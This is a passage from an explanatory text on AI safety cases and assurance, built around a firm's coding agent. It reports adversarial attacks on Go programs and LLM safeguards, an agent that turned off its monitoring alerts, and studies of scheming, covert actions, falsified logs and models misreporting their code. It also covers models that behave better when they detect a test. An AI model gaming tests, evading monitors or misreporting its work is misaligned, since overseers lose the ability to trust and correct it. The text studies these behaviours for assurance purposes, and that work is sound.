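The firm might also be wrong about which conditions it will face. Avižienis and colleagues describe this problem in systems that run the same computation on several channels in case one fails. Identical channels protect against hardware faults if the hardware fails independently, but a design flaw is present in every channel. Something similar could happen if the firm used a second copy of the model to check the first copy's work, since a ticket that causes an error in one copy may well cause one in the other. A safety case should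 therefore record the domain assumption that operating conditions will stay within *C* and name somebody to check it.

### What 3,000 clean tasks support

The engineers decide that 600 trials are too few. They draw 3,000 tasks at random from the past year's tickets and switch off the network filter to observe the agent alone. They count any attempt to contact an unlisted host as a violation, and find none.

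As with the vacuum cleaner's 3,000 clean trials, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the agent breaks its rule on no more than about 0.1% of tasks. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* clean tasks is the violation rate *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large samples, this is close to 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

Suppose the firm also gives the agent automated maintenance jobs, which brings its work to 10,000 tasks a week. A rate of 0.1% would then mean ten violations a week, or 260 in six months. The true number may be zero, but the clean result is also compatible with ten a week, and the firm can't accept that risk if each violation could expose a practice's patients. The original 600 trials were compatible with about 50 a week. To bring the bound down to one violation in six months, the engineers would need nearly 780,000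 clean tasks.

The bound also holds only if each sampled task is an independent draw from the mix that the agent will meet, and if somebody can reliably tell whether the agent broke the rule. If one ticket in 100,000 is of a kind that makes the agent break the rule, a sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing none, so the agent would probably pass. If that kind later rises to one in 100, the firm gets about 100 violations a week, although the bound correctly calculated from last year's tickets was ten. The agent must also behave the same way in trials as at work, which is in doubt for models that can detect when they are being tested.

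With the network filter on, the engineers can argue for the universal form instead. The filter drops every connection to an unlisted host, whatever the ticket contains, and it is a small program that people can examine line by line. The robustness claim is then about the agent and the filter together, so the engineers have to show that the agent can't switch the filter off or get round it. That is still hard to show, but it doesn't depend on guessing what customers will write.

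### Defeating superhuman Go programs

When an AI system fails, people can often dispute whether its objective was right. The board game Go leaves little room for this dispute because written rules determine the winner. KataGo, a free program trained by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human professionals in normal play. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so no program plays perfectly, but one might expect a program this strong never to lose to an opponent that an amateur can beat.

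*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained by repeatedly playing a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see the network's output for any position, but not its internal values. It learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead), after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

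KataGo failed at its own objective in those games, although human players would probably have regarded them as already won by KataGo. Some readers concluded that the trick only exploited an odd scoring rule, which would put the fault in the specification. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under this rule, and that they had set it to play by the rule and turned off its optional features for human-style play.

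The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch created a new weakness, because passing is the best move in some positions, and there the patched program needlessly gave up its own stones.

A second adversary, trained against the patched program, exposed a much more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to play well beyond human strength. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of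 50 games.

The adversary plays poor Go and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. People had played KataGo since 2019 and, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the flaw. Those games were good evidence of how KataGo would perform against ordinary opponents, but very weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent looking for a flaw.

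### Attempts to repair the flaw

The natural response is to train the program on the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences. They judged each defence by whether the program still made losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing power an attacker needed to beat it, and whether extra thinking time let it overcome its weaknesses.

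KataGo's developer had already trained it on positions from the attack. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against that attack. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Against attacks already known | Against newly trained adversaries |
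|---|---|---|
| Attack positions added to training | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% of games at 512 positions per move; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Won over 95% of games against the latest known adversary at 256 positions per move | Lost 81% at 512 and 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 | Lost 78% at 65,536 |

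Most of the successful new attacks were variants of the old one that changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. To a human, the differences are slight and the defence is much the same. The exception was an adversary that got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing.

The defences gave some protection. After the nine rounds, a new adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds, however, still won 42% at 65,536 positions, after using 26% as much computing power as the defended program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as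 much computing power as learning to resist them.

The transformer result counts against the theory that convolutional networks cause the flaw, although a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that only plays against itself may settle into shared mistakes. In *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of the research, a commenter who identified himself as KataGo's developer wrote that the same cyclic attack had beaten the transformer, and doubted that the particular variant was very significant.

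A later network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks looks more promising (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). Across 720 games from positions where a ring had already begun to form, the original cyclic adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. The transformer in Tseng's study also did well against the original adversary, then lost most of its games to a retrained one.

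Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually fragile. Tseng and colleagues see Go as an unusually easy case for robustness, because the attacker can make only legal moves and the programs are so strong. The experiments can't establish which view is right, but they do show that excellent average performance doesn't imply good worst-case performance, even in a field where that inference looked safe.

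A safety case that makes a claim about adversaries therefore has to describe them, including what access they have and how much effort they can put in. In both studies, the attackers could query a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked. The firm could exclude such attackers from *C*, since outsiders can't download its agent. But an attacker could practise on a similar system. The Go results suggest this can work, because the cyclic adversary beat Leela Zero, a different program, in 6.1% of games without any further training.

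### Safeguards on language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that block harmful questions or answers. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, re-examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Those earlier tests had mostly used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each one, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

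Some safeguards have nevertheless become much harder to beat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time experts needed to get past the safeguards against one kind of biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Any claim that these safeguards hold against every attacker is therefore false. The later model's safeguards may stop people with limited skill and an hour to spare, but that claim would need its own evidence, because an expert can share a method with people who couldn't have found it.

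Ordinary software has a similar difficulty. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set some AI agents to attack programs and others to repair them. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of these, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker then read the repair and found another way in. The rounds came from continuing contests, so they are not independent trials, and a faulty program differs from a model that refuses requests. In both settings, though, a developer who reports only that the old attack no longer works has not shown that the system can resist new ones.

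### Goal misgeneralisation

Some failures are harder to classify as failures of specification or robustness. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump and dodge as well as before, but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

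Shah and colleagues (2022) summarize the argument for calling this a robustness failure in their title, *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for collecting the coin and earned nothing for running past it. That objective was correct wherever the coin was, but the agent failed to meet it when conditions changed.

It can be called a specification failure if the training levels count as part of the specification. In those levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so nothing the designers provided favoured one over the other. The repair supports this view, because Langosco and colleagues made the failure much rarer by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels, without changing the reward.

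The first argument is better for a safety case. Training levels are a means of getting a system to meet its specification, not part of the specification. Designers may have to fix the training to get the system to meet the true specification, just as they may have to buy a better camera. Which claim failed depends on what the developers wrote, as it did with the agent that rewrote a failing test. If they wrote only "behave as in these examples", and the examples fit both goals, the behaviour doesn't violate the specification, and the specification claim is the one that failed.

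The coding agent could fail in this way too. Suppose that in every trial, the package hosts named in the documentation happened to be on the approved list. The agent might have learned to use whatever host the documentation names, which in the trials would look the same as obeying the rule. It would then try to contact an unlisted host the first time one appeared in the documentation. The rule plainly forbids this, so the engineers should keep the rule and withdraw the robustness claim.

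### Adversarial examples as useful features

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a system fail. Changing a photograph in a way people can't see may lead an image classifier to label a dog as a cat. Most researchers treated such errors as a plain failure of robustness until *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offered another explanation.

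Researchers altered training images, in ways people could not see, so that a classifier mistook each for another class. They then labelled each image with the mistaken class, so to a person the new training set looked full of errors, such as dogs labelled as cats. A fresh classifier trained on this set did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. A classifier that relies on these invisible patterns must therefore have learned real information about what cats and dogs look like in photographs.

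"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" gives the best argument for treating adversarial examples as a specification failure. The developers asked for accurate labels but never specified that the classifier should use only the features that people use. The training objective rewarded the classifier for using other patterns that predict the label, so it learned them. In a published discussion of the paper, Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are "just bugs, too". He constructed examples that fool a classifier without containing such patterns, so the explanation doesn't cover every case.

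If the specification requires the classifier to label a dog as a dog, and *C* includes photographs with small alterations, the classifier breaks its specification within *C* when it mislabels an altered photograph of a dog. This is a robustness failure whichever explanation of the error is right, even if the pattern that misled the classifier was useful on other photographs.

The two sides are mostly judging the classifier against different specifications, such as a training objective that rewards accuracy on ordinary photographs and a rule about what the classifier must do in use. Suppose a car has to recognise stop signs, and the hazard is that someone alters a sign so that the car drives through. If the safety case specifies that the car must also recognise altered signs, a successful alteration refutes the robustness claim. If it specifies only accuracy on unaltered signs, the classifier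 may meet that specification perfectly, but the car still drives through the altered sign, so the specification claim is false.

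## Whether the evidence justifies confidence

The engineers at the dental-software firm have a rule, a network filter and 3,000 tasks on which the agent never broke the rule. Their director has to decide whether to let the agent work on real tickets, so she asks how sure they are that it is safe. One engineer says the team has done a great deal of assurance. Another says the system will have assurance built in, because a monitor will watch the agent. Neither answers her question, because each uses "assurance" in a different sense from the one she needs.

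### Three meanings of assurance

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard for systems and software assurance, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim is or will be true. The director is asking for assurance in this sense.

Engineers who say they have "done" assurance mean that they have audited, tested and reviewed a system. That work may or may not produce grounds for confidence. For example, a firm can audit an agent for a year and learn only that it can't tell whether the agent is safe.

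DeepMind's 2018 post is closer to the view of an engineer who wants to build assurance into a system. It includes two groups of methods under assurance. Monitoring methods inspect a system and predict what it will do, and enforcement methods restrict it. CSET focuses mainly on inspection and asks whether human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. Understanding often helps people judge a claim about a system, but an engineer may understand an agent very well and know that it is dangerous.

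### A monitor that can stop the agent

Suppose the firm's monitor is a second program that reads and records each command before the agent runs it, and suspends the agent if the command looks likely to expose patients' records. DeepMind's scheme classifies the monitor as assurance because it both inspects and restrains the agent. There are practical reasons to keep that classification, since one team will build the monitor and the log entry giving the reason for a suspension may later be used as evidence in the safety case.

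The monitor's two functions, logging commands and suspending the agent, support different claims. The log is evidence about the agent. The power to suspend the agent is part of the system that the firm has to show is safe, because it changes what the firm is running. The firm could also use a monitor that only logs commands, which would not stop the agent, or one that only suspends the agent, which might protect every patient without the engineers learning anything.

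Safety engineers face the same problem whenever they add protection. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a fire in an aircraft's electronics bay. Engineers can add a fire-suppression system, but they must then consider the hazards that arise if it fails.

The monitor therefore needs its own specification claim: if it suspends the agent in every case its rules describe, the records will stay inside the firm. This claim would be false if the rules covered network connections but ignored comments on tickets, because the ticket system e-mails those comments to customers. Suspending the agent can also do harm. If the monitor stops it halfway through reorganising the appointments table, 40 practices may be unable to see their bookings.

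A safety case that relies on a monitor also needs a robustness claim, for example that the monitor still recognises dangerous commands when it is overloaded or when the agent has spread one command across several files. In practice, a monitor can fail for a much simpler reason. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) recounts a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from its monitoring and turned off the security alerts.

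The engineers need to know how much the monitor misses before they can use its log to support any claim about the agent. Suppose the monitor flags six real attempts to send records out in its first month. If it catches 60% of attempts, there were probably about ten, and it missed about four. If it catches 99%, there were probably only six. The engineers can estimate the catch rate by planting harmless imitations of these attempts and counting how many the monitor flags, although imitations may be easier to spot than real attempts.

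Adding a monitor can also make older evidence less relevant. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Because both the model and the monitoring had changed, the restored system needed its own evidence, separate from the failures of the withdrawn system.

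A monitor can still be worth the extra claims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, relatively simple programs that check a system's behaviour as it runs. Guards suit tasks where checking a result is easier than producing it. If engineers can analyse a guard thoroughly, it can increase both the system's safety and confidence in that safety. Running a second, independently developed version of the main component probably increases safety too, but it adds less confidence because it is hard to measure how often both versions will fail together. The firm's network filter is a guard. If the firm's monitor uses a language model to read commands, it will be much harder to analyse.

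### Safe without evidence, documented without safety

Suppose a supplier offers a firm a coding agent that, in six months of work, would never break the firm's rule against leaking records. But the supplier won't say which model the agent uses, replaces the model without notice and forbids customers to test it. The firm can't distinguish this agent from one that leaks records every week, so its director is right to turn the agent down even though it is safe.

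The second supplier's agent comes with 400 pages of honest test reports, signed at every stage. The supplier's own staff wrote all the test tickets, and none had a spreadsheet attached. Dental practices routinely attach spreadsheets, and the agent uploads them to a public conversion site. A director who judged the evidence by its length would approve the agent, even though the tests never covered this failure.

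An assurance claim is about the evidence for other claims, not about the agent itself. For example, the second supplier's agent would be just as dangerous if the supplier lost all its reports.

New evidence can also change how much confidence is justified. Anthropic publishes a system card describing each major model's tests and risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developers did not intend, as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to its increased uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore reflects both the harm Anthropic expects and its uncertainty about that estimate, and readers can't tell how much each contributes.

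An assurance claim also has to specify what the evidence supports. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the aircraft's systems met their safety requirements. They trace such accidents to the requirements themselves, and give the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down, relied on a single sensor, and its designers had not dealt with the hazard of that sensor failing. Evidence that the software met its requirements could not have revealed this omission.

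### Combining a claim with the doubt about it

Bloomfield and Rushby say a safety case should deliver two judgements: how safe the system is, and how confident people can be in that assessment. For an aircraft, the first might be that a critical failure has a probability below one in a billion per hour. The second might be 95% confidence, which they interpret as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

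In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to distinguish a claim from confidence in it. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in twenty, and that record is a good guide to the future, the forecaster can predict a sunny day with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the forecasting, not tomorrow's weather. Even if the forecast were a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun, confidence in it would be a separate number.

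The director needs to combine the two numbers. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system will be safe as a function of both, but don't specify the function. Reliability engineers have a way to combine them for the chance of failure on a single use. Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood had argued that safety arguments should express confidence as a probability. In 2011, with Peter Bishop and two other colleagues, they worked out the consequences in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

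Let *q* be the true chance that the agent breaks its rule on one task. Nobody knows *q*, but the engineers believe that it is at most *p*, with doubt *x*. In other words, they give a probability of 1 − *x* to *q* being no higher than *p*, and a probability of *x* to its being higher. If their belief is true, the chance of failure is at most *p*. If it is false, they have said nothing about how high *q* might be, so a cautious reader assumes that the agent fails every time. Weighting each case by its probability gives

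P(failure on one task) ≤ (1 − *x*)*p* + *x*

With *p* = 0.001 and *x* = 0.05, the limit is 0.00095 + 0.05, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of it is doubt, so a stronger claim about the agent barely helps unless the engineers also become more confident:

| Claimed failure rate, *p* | Doubt, *x* | Limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 5.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 5.01% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.6% |

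The engineers think it 95% likely that the agent fails on no more than one task in 1,000, but they have not ruled out a far higher failure rate. The 5.1% therefore does not mean that they expect one task in twenty to go wrong. Running more tasks does not average out their doubt, because if they are wrong about *q*, they are wrong about it on every task.

The formula may look too gloomy, since an agent that broke its rule every time would hardly have got through 3,000 tasks. That is a fair complaint, and the engineers can act on it by saying how bad they think the bad case could be. Suppose they have 5% doubt that the rate is at most 0.1%, but only 0.5% doubt that it is at most 1%. The limit is then

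(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.045 × 0.01) + (0.005 × 1) = 0.0064

or 0.64%, about an eighth of the earlier figure. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a "chain of confidence" that applies this reasoning repeatedly, with each step modelling how wrong the last might be. The chain still ends in some doubt with no limit on the harm, and in this example that last 0.5% makes up most of the total.

### A 95% bound is not a 95% belief

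The clean tasks gave the engineers a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, which does not by itself justify setting *x* at 0.05. The bound means that a bad agent, one that breaks its rule on more than one task in 1,000, would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result. The director wants to know the chance that an agent with a clean result is bad, which also depends on how likely a bad agent was before the trials.

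Suppose every agent on the market is either sound, and never breaks the rule, or flawed, and breaks it on slightly more than one task in 1,000. The same 3,000 clean tasks then leave very different doubts:

| Chance that the agent was flawed, before the trials | Chance that it is flawed, after 3,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 31% |

The bound also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in trials as in deployment. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the agent obeys its rule in every trial but often breaks it in deployment. Successful trials can't bring that probability below 10%, however many the engineers run, because such an agent would pass them all.

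Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to ask how much each piece of evidence adds to their belief in a claim, and whether it also supports the opposite claim.

### When models recognise a test

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a study that made clear how evidence is affected by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They studied scheming, in which a model pretends to share people's goals while secretly pursuing others. The researchers could not observe a secret goal directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

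Researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. One rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Another requires the model to refuse a task and report the problem if it can't keep to the rules. They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different people built these environments separately from the training ones, so a model could not pass by repeating what it had learned in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, although rare but serious failures remained.

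Such a fall may mean that the training removed the tendency to scheme, or that it taught the models to hide it better. Developers usually fix unwanted behaviour by training until it disappears from their tests, but scheming would disappear from the tests in either case. OpenAI compares the second possibility to a person who is punished for cheating and becomes more careful but no more honest.

The result is also harder to interpret because awareness of being tested can itself reduce scheming. After the training, the models recognised more often that they were being evaluated. To test the effect of this awareness, the researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they added them. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

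The same training produced a much smaller improvement on conversations representative of how people use ChatGPT, where it reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently, and it does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller. Still, the training may have made the models safer while making tests of them less informative.

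Leaving out the safety training would not solve the problem. In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya that examined an earlier stage of o3's training, which rewarded capabilities and came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had not trained on such tests.

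The follow-up also measured "metagaming", reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model outside the task's story. In one environment, an agent records values above a permitted limit and faces pressure to falsify the log. Between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, misaligned actions there fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In another environment, where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

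Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

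The difference seems to have come from the models' guesses about the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. The researchers had only six models and could match test cases to real ones only roughly. But since the distortion can raise or lower results, a developer can't correct for it by discounting every good result.

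Anthropic's system cards show that models' awareness of being tested is becoming harder to ignore. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said it recognised the tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models.

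The company now also looks for awareness of being tested that a model does not voice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released by November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link awareness of the test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

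cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, a reader knows that the tests are a doubtful guide to real use but can't work out how much doubt to add.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test using a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This tentative result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and the line may have acted partly as a hint to behave.

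peralice also found that judging the model by its own account of its work could be misleading. On a larger set of tasks, Fable 5.2 had seemed to cheat very rarely, and the few runs that the graders flagged looked like grading errors. On closer inspection, the model had given false descriptions of the numbers in its code.

Developers are trying to make their tests harder for models to recognise as tests. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI warns that even a replay of real conversations can look artificial if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. Newer models may also see through settings that seemed real to earlier ones.

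### Evidence besides behaviour

Business Standard reports that Anthropic concedes models may recognise its tests more often than it can detect, and that it intends to keep parallel lines of argument. Some of these could use evidence from inside the model. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns it associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, then repeated its behavioural audits. The model cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the businesses deploying it, and the effects on other tests were limited, according to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

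The ordinary tests may have made the model look safer than it is. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing that suspicion removed a defence the model would also have in real use. Suppression reduced what the model wrote about being in a test, but seems to have had much less effect on awareness it did not express.

Records from real use are still evidence of behaviour, but they avoid the artificial setting of a test. They may also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model. But a failure in real use can harm somebody. A developer can reduce that danger by first releasing the model to a few users and monitoring it, although a model that behaves well only when there are signs of monitoring might pass this trial too.

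Mathematical proof is a more ambitious alternative. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. If the proof covers every input, it doesn't matter whether the AI system recognises a test. But the proof holds in the real world only if the mathematical model is accurate enough, and only for the harms that the description rules out. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps in conventional safety engineering. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis or checking the requirements, which they count among the steps most likely to go wrong.

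Some arguments from design need much less mathematics. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb. Engineers can answer it much more convincingly by pointing out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion than by calculating that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel together in a dangerous arrangement.

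The dental firm could make a similar argument by filling the test database with invented patients. An agent that never receives a real record can't send one out, whether or not it thinks someone is watching. The engineers would have to make sure that no real records reached it by another route, such as customers' tickets, which often include patients' names.

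## How arguments swap one claim for another

The engineers at the dental-software firm have filled the test database with invented patients and switched the network filter back on. The first draft of their safety case contains this sentence: "The agent completed 3,000 tasks without breaking its rule, so it is safe to use." The 3,000 tasks are evidence about robustness, but the conclusion is about harm to patients. The engineers connected the two by assuming, without writing it down, that the rule covers every way a record could leave the firm and that future tickets will resemble last year's.

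People leave premises out of arguments all the time. Someone who says "it's raining, so take an umbrella" needn't add that umbrellas keep off the rain. In a safety case, though, the missing premise is often the hardest one to establish, and a reader who doesn't notice the gap won't ask for evidence to fill it. Six of these substitutions are common:

| Premise offered | Conclusion drawn | Missing premise | What would supply it |
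|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers verified the system | It is safe | Meeting the specification controls the hazards, and the proof's assumptions are true | An argument for the specification, and tests of the assumptions |
| It passed the tests | It is robust | The tests represent the stated conditions and measure what their name suggests | A sampling argument, and evidence that scores predict behaviour in use |
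| Nobody found a problem | There is no problem | The search would probably have found one | The share of planted faults that the search catches |
| The developer followed the process | The product is safe | The process reliably produces safe products of this kind | A track record, and direct evidence about this product |
| The safeguard is robust | The hazard is controlled | Every serious route to the harm passes through the safeguard | An analysis of the routes |
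| The system reached the pass mark | It meets the requirement | The pass mark still tracks the requirement after people have aimed at it | A fresh measure that nobody has aimed at |

### Verified, so safe

The inference from "verified" to "safe" looks strongest in formal verification, where engineers write the specification in a precise language and a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof that the program meets it.

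Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three programs with such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that users can still get correct answers when a server crashes. The servers coordinate through a protocol, which is notoriously hard to implement. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, disrupting the programs with faulty network traffic and disk errors, and checking whether bugs from one program also occurred in the others.

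| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proven program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its saved data before it had safely written the replacement, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proof checker crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
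| The proven protocols | 0 | |

These bugs undermine different claims. The connecting code failed because it did not behave as the proofs assumed. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Its developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network has the properties they had stated. They were right about the proof, but the guarantee does not help a user whose server returns out-of-date data because the network lacks those properties. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang.

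The bugs in the tools undermine the assurance claim. IronFleet's build tool read the first message from the verifier and ignored a later one reporting a crash. It would then approve any program, even one containing an obvious contradiction. The version its developers distributed also included a proof checker that crashed on startup because they had packaged it with incompatible libraries. An engineer could have seen a report of success when nothing had been proved.

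IronFleet's specification had a bug, although the program itself worked properly. The program recognised duplicate requests and ignored them, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch this protection off, and the program still passed verification. If the altered program had been handling bank transfers, a customer could have paid twice even though the proof was valid.

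The study also gives good evidence in favour of verification, because the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs in the three verified programs, but found none. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified programs, they found 12. They warn against comparing the counts directly, since the unverified programs were larger and had far more users. The verified programs were research prototypes, and other parts of them may contain bugs that the researchers missed.

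To supply part of the missing premise, Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the boundary between proven and unproven code. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The boundary usually contains only a few hundred lines, so testing it thoroughly takes much less work than testing everything. But these tests can't establish that the specification suits the program's users. For example, a hospital that stored its records in a flawless version of Verdi would still need to decide who may read them.

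### Passed the tests, so robust

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and its makers usually name it after an ability. The name makes it easy to forget that the score measures performance on those tasks. Someone who concludes from the score that a system has the ability, and will show it in use, must also assume that the tasks represent the conditions of use and that the score reflects the ability and not something else. Psychologists call the second condition construct validity.

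Suppose a supplier advertises that its coding agent scored 98% on a data-protection benchmark of 500 questions about whether particular disclosures of personal data are lawful. The score is good evidence that the agent can answer such questions. But the firm wants to know whether the agent will paste a patient's details into a comment while explaining a bug, and an agent that knows the law might still do that. If the supplier's training data included the questions, the score may not even be evidence of legal knowledge.

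The supplier could support the inference by running several agents on both the benchmark and realistic tickets. If the agents with higher scores leaked fewer records, the benchmark would be a useful guide to leakage in similar agents. If they leaked just as often, it would be measuring something else, however difficult its questions were. A larger benchmark of the same kind would not help, because more questions make the score more precise without changing what it measures.

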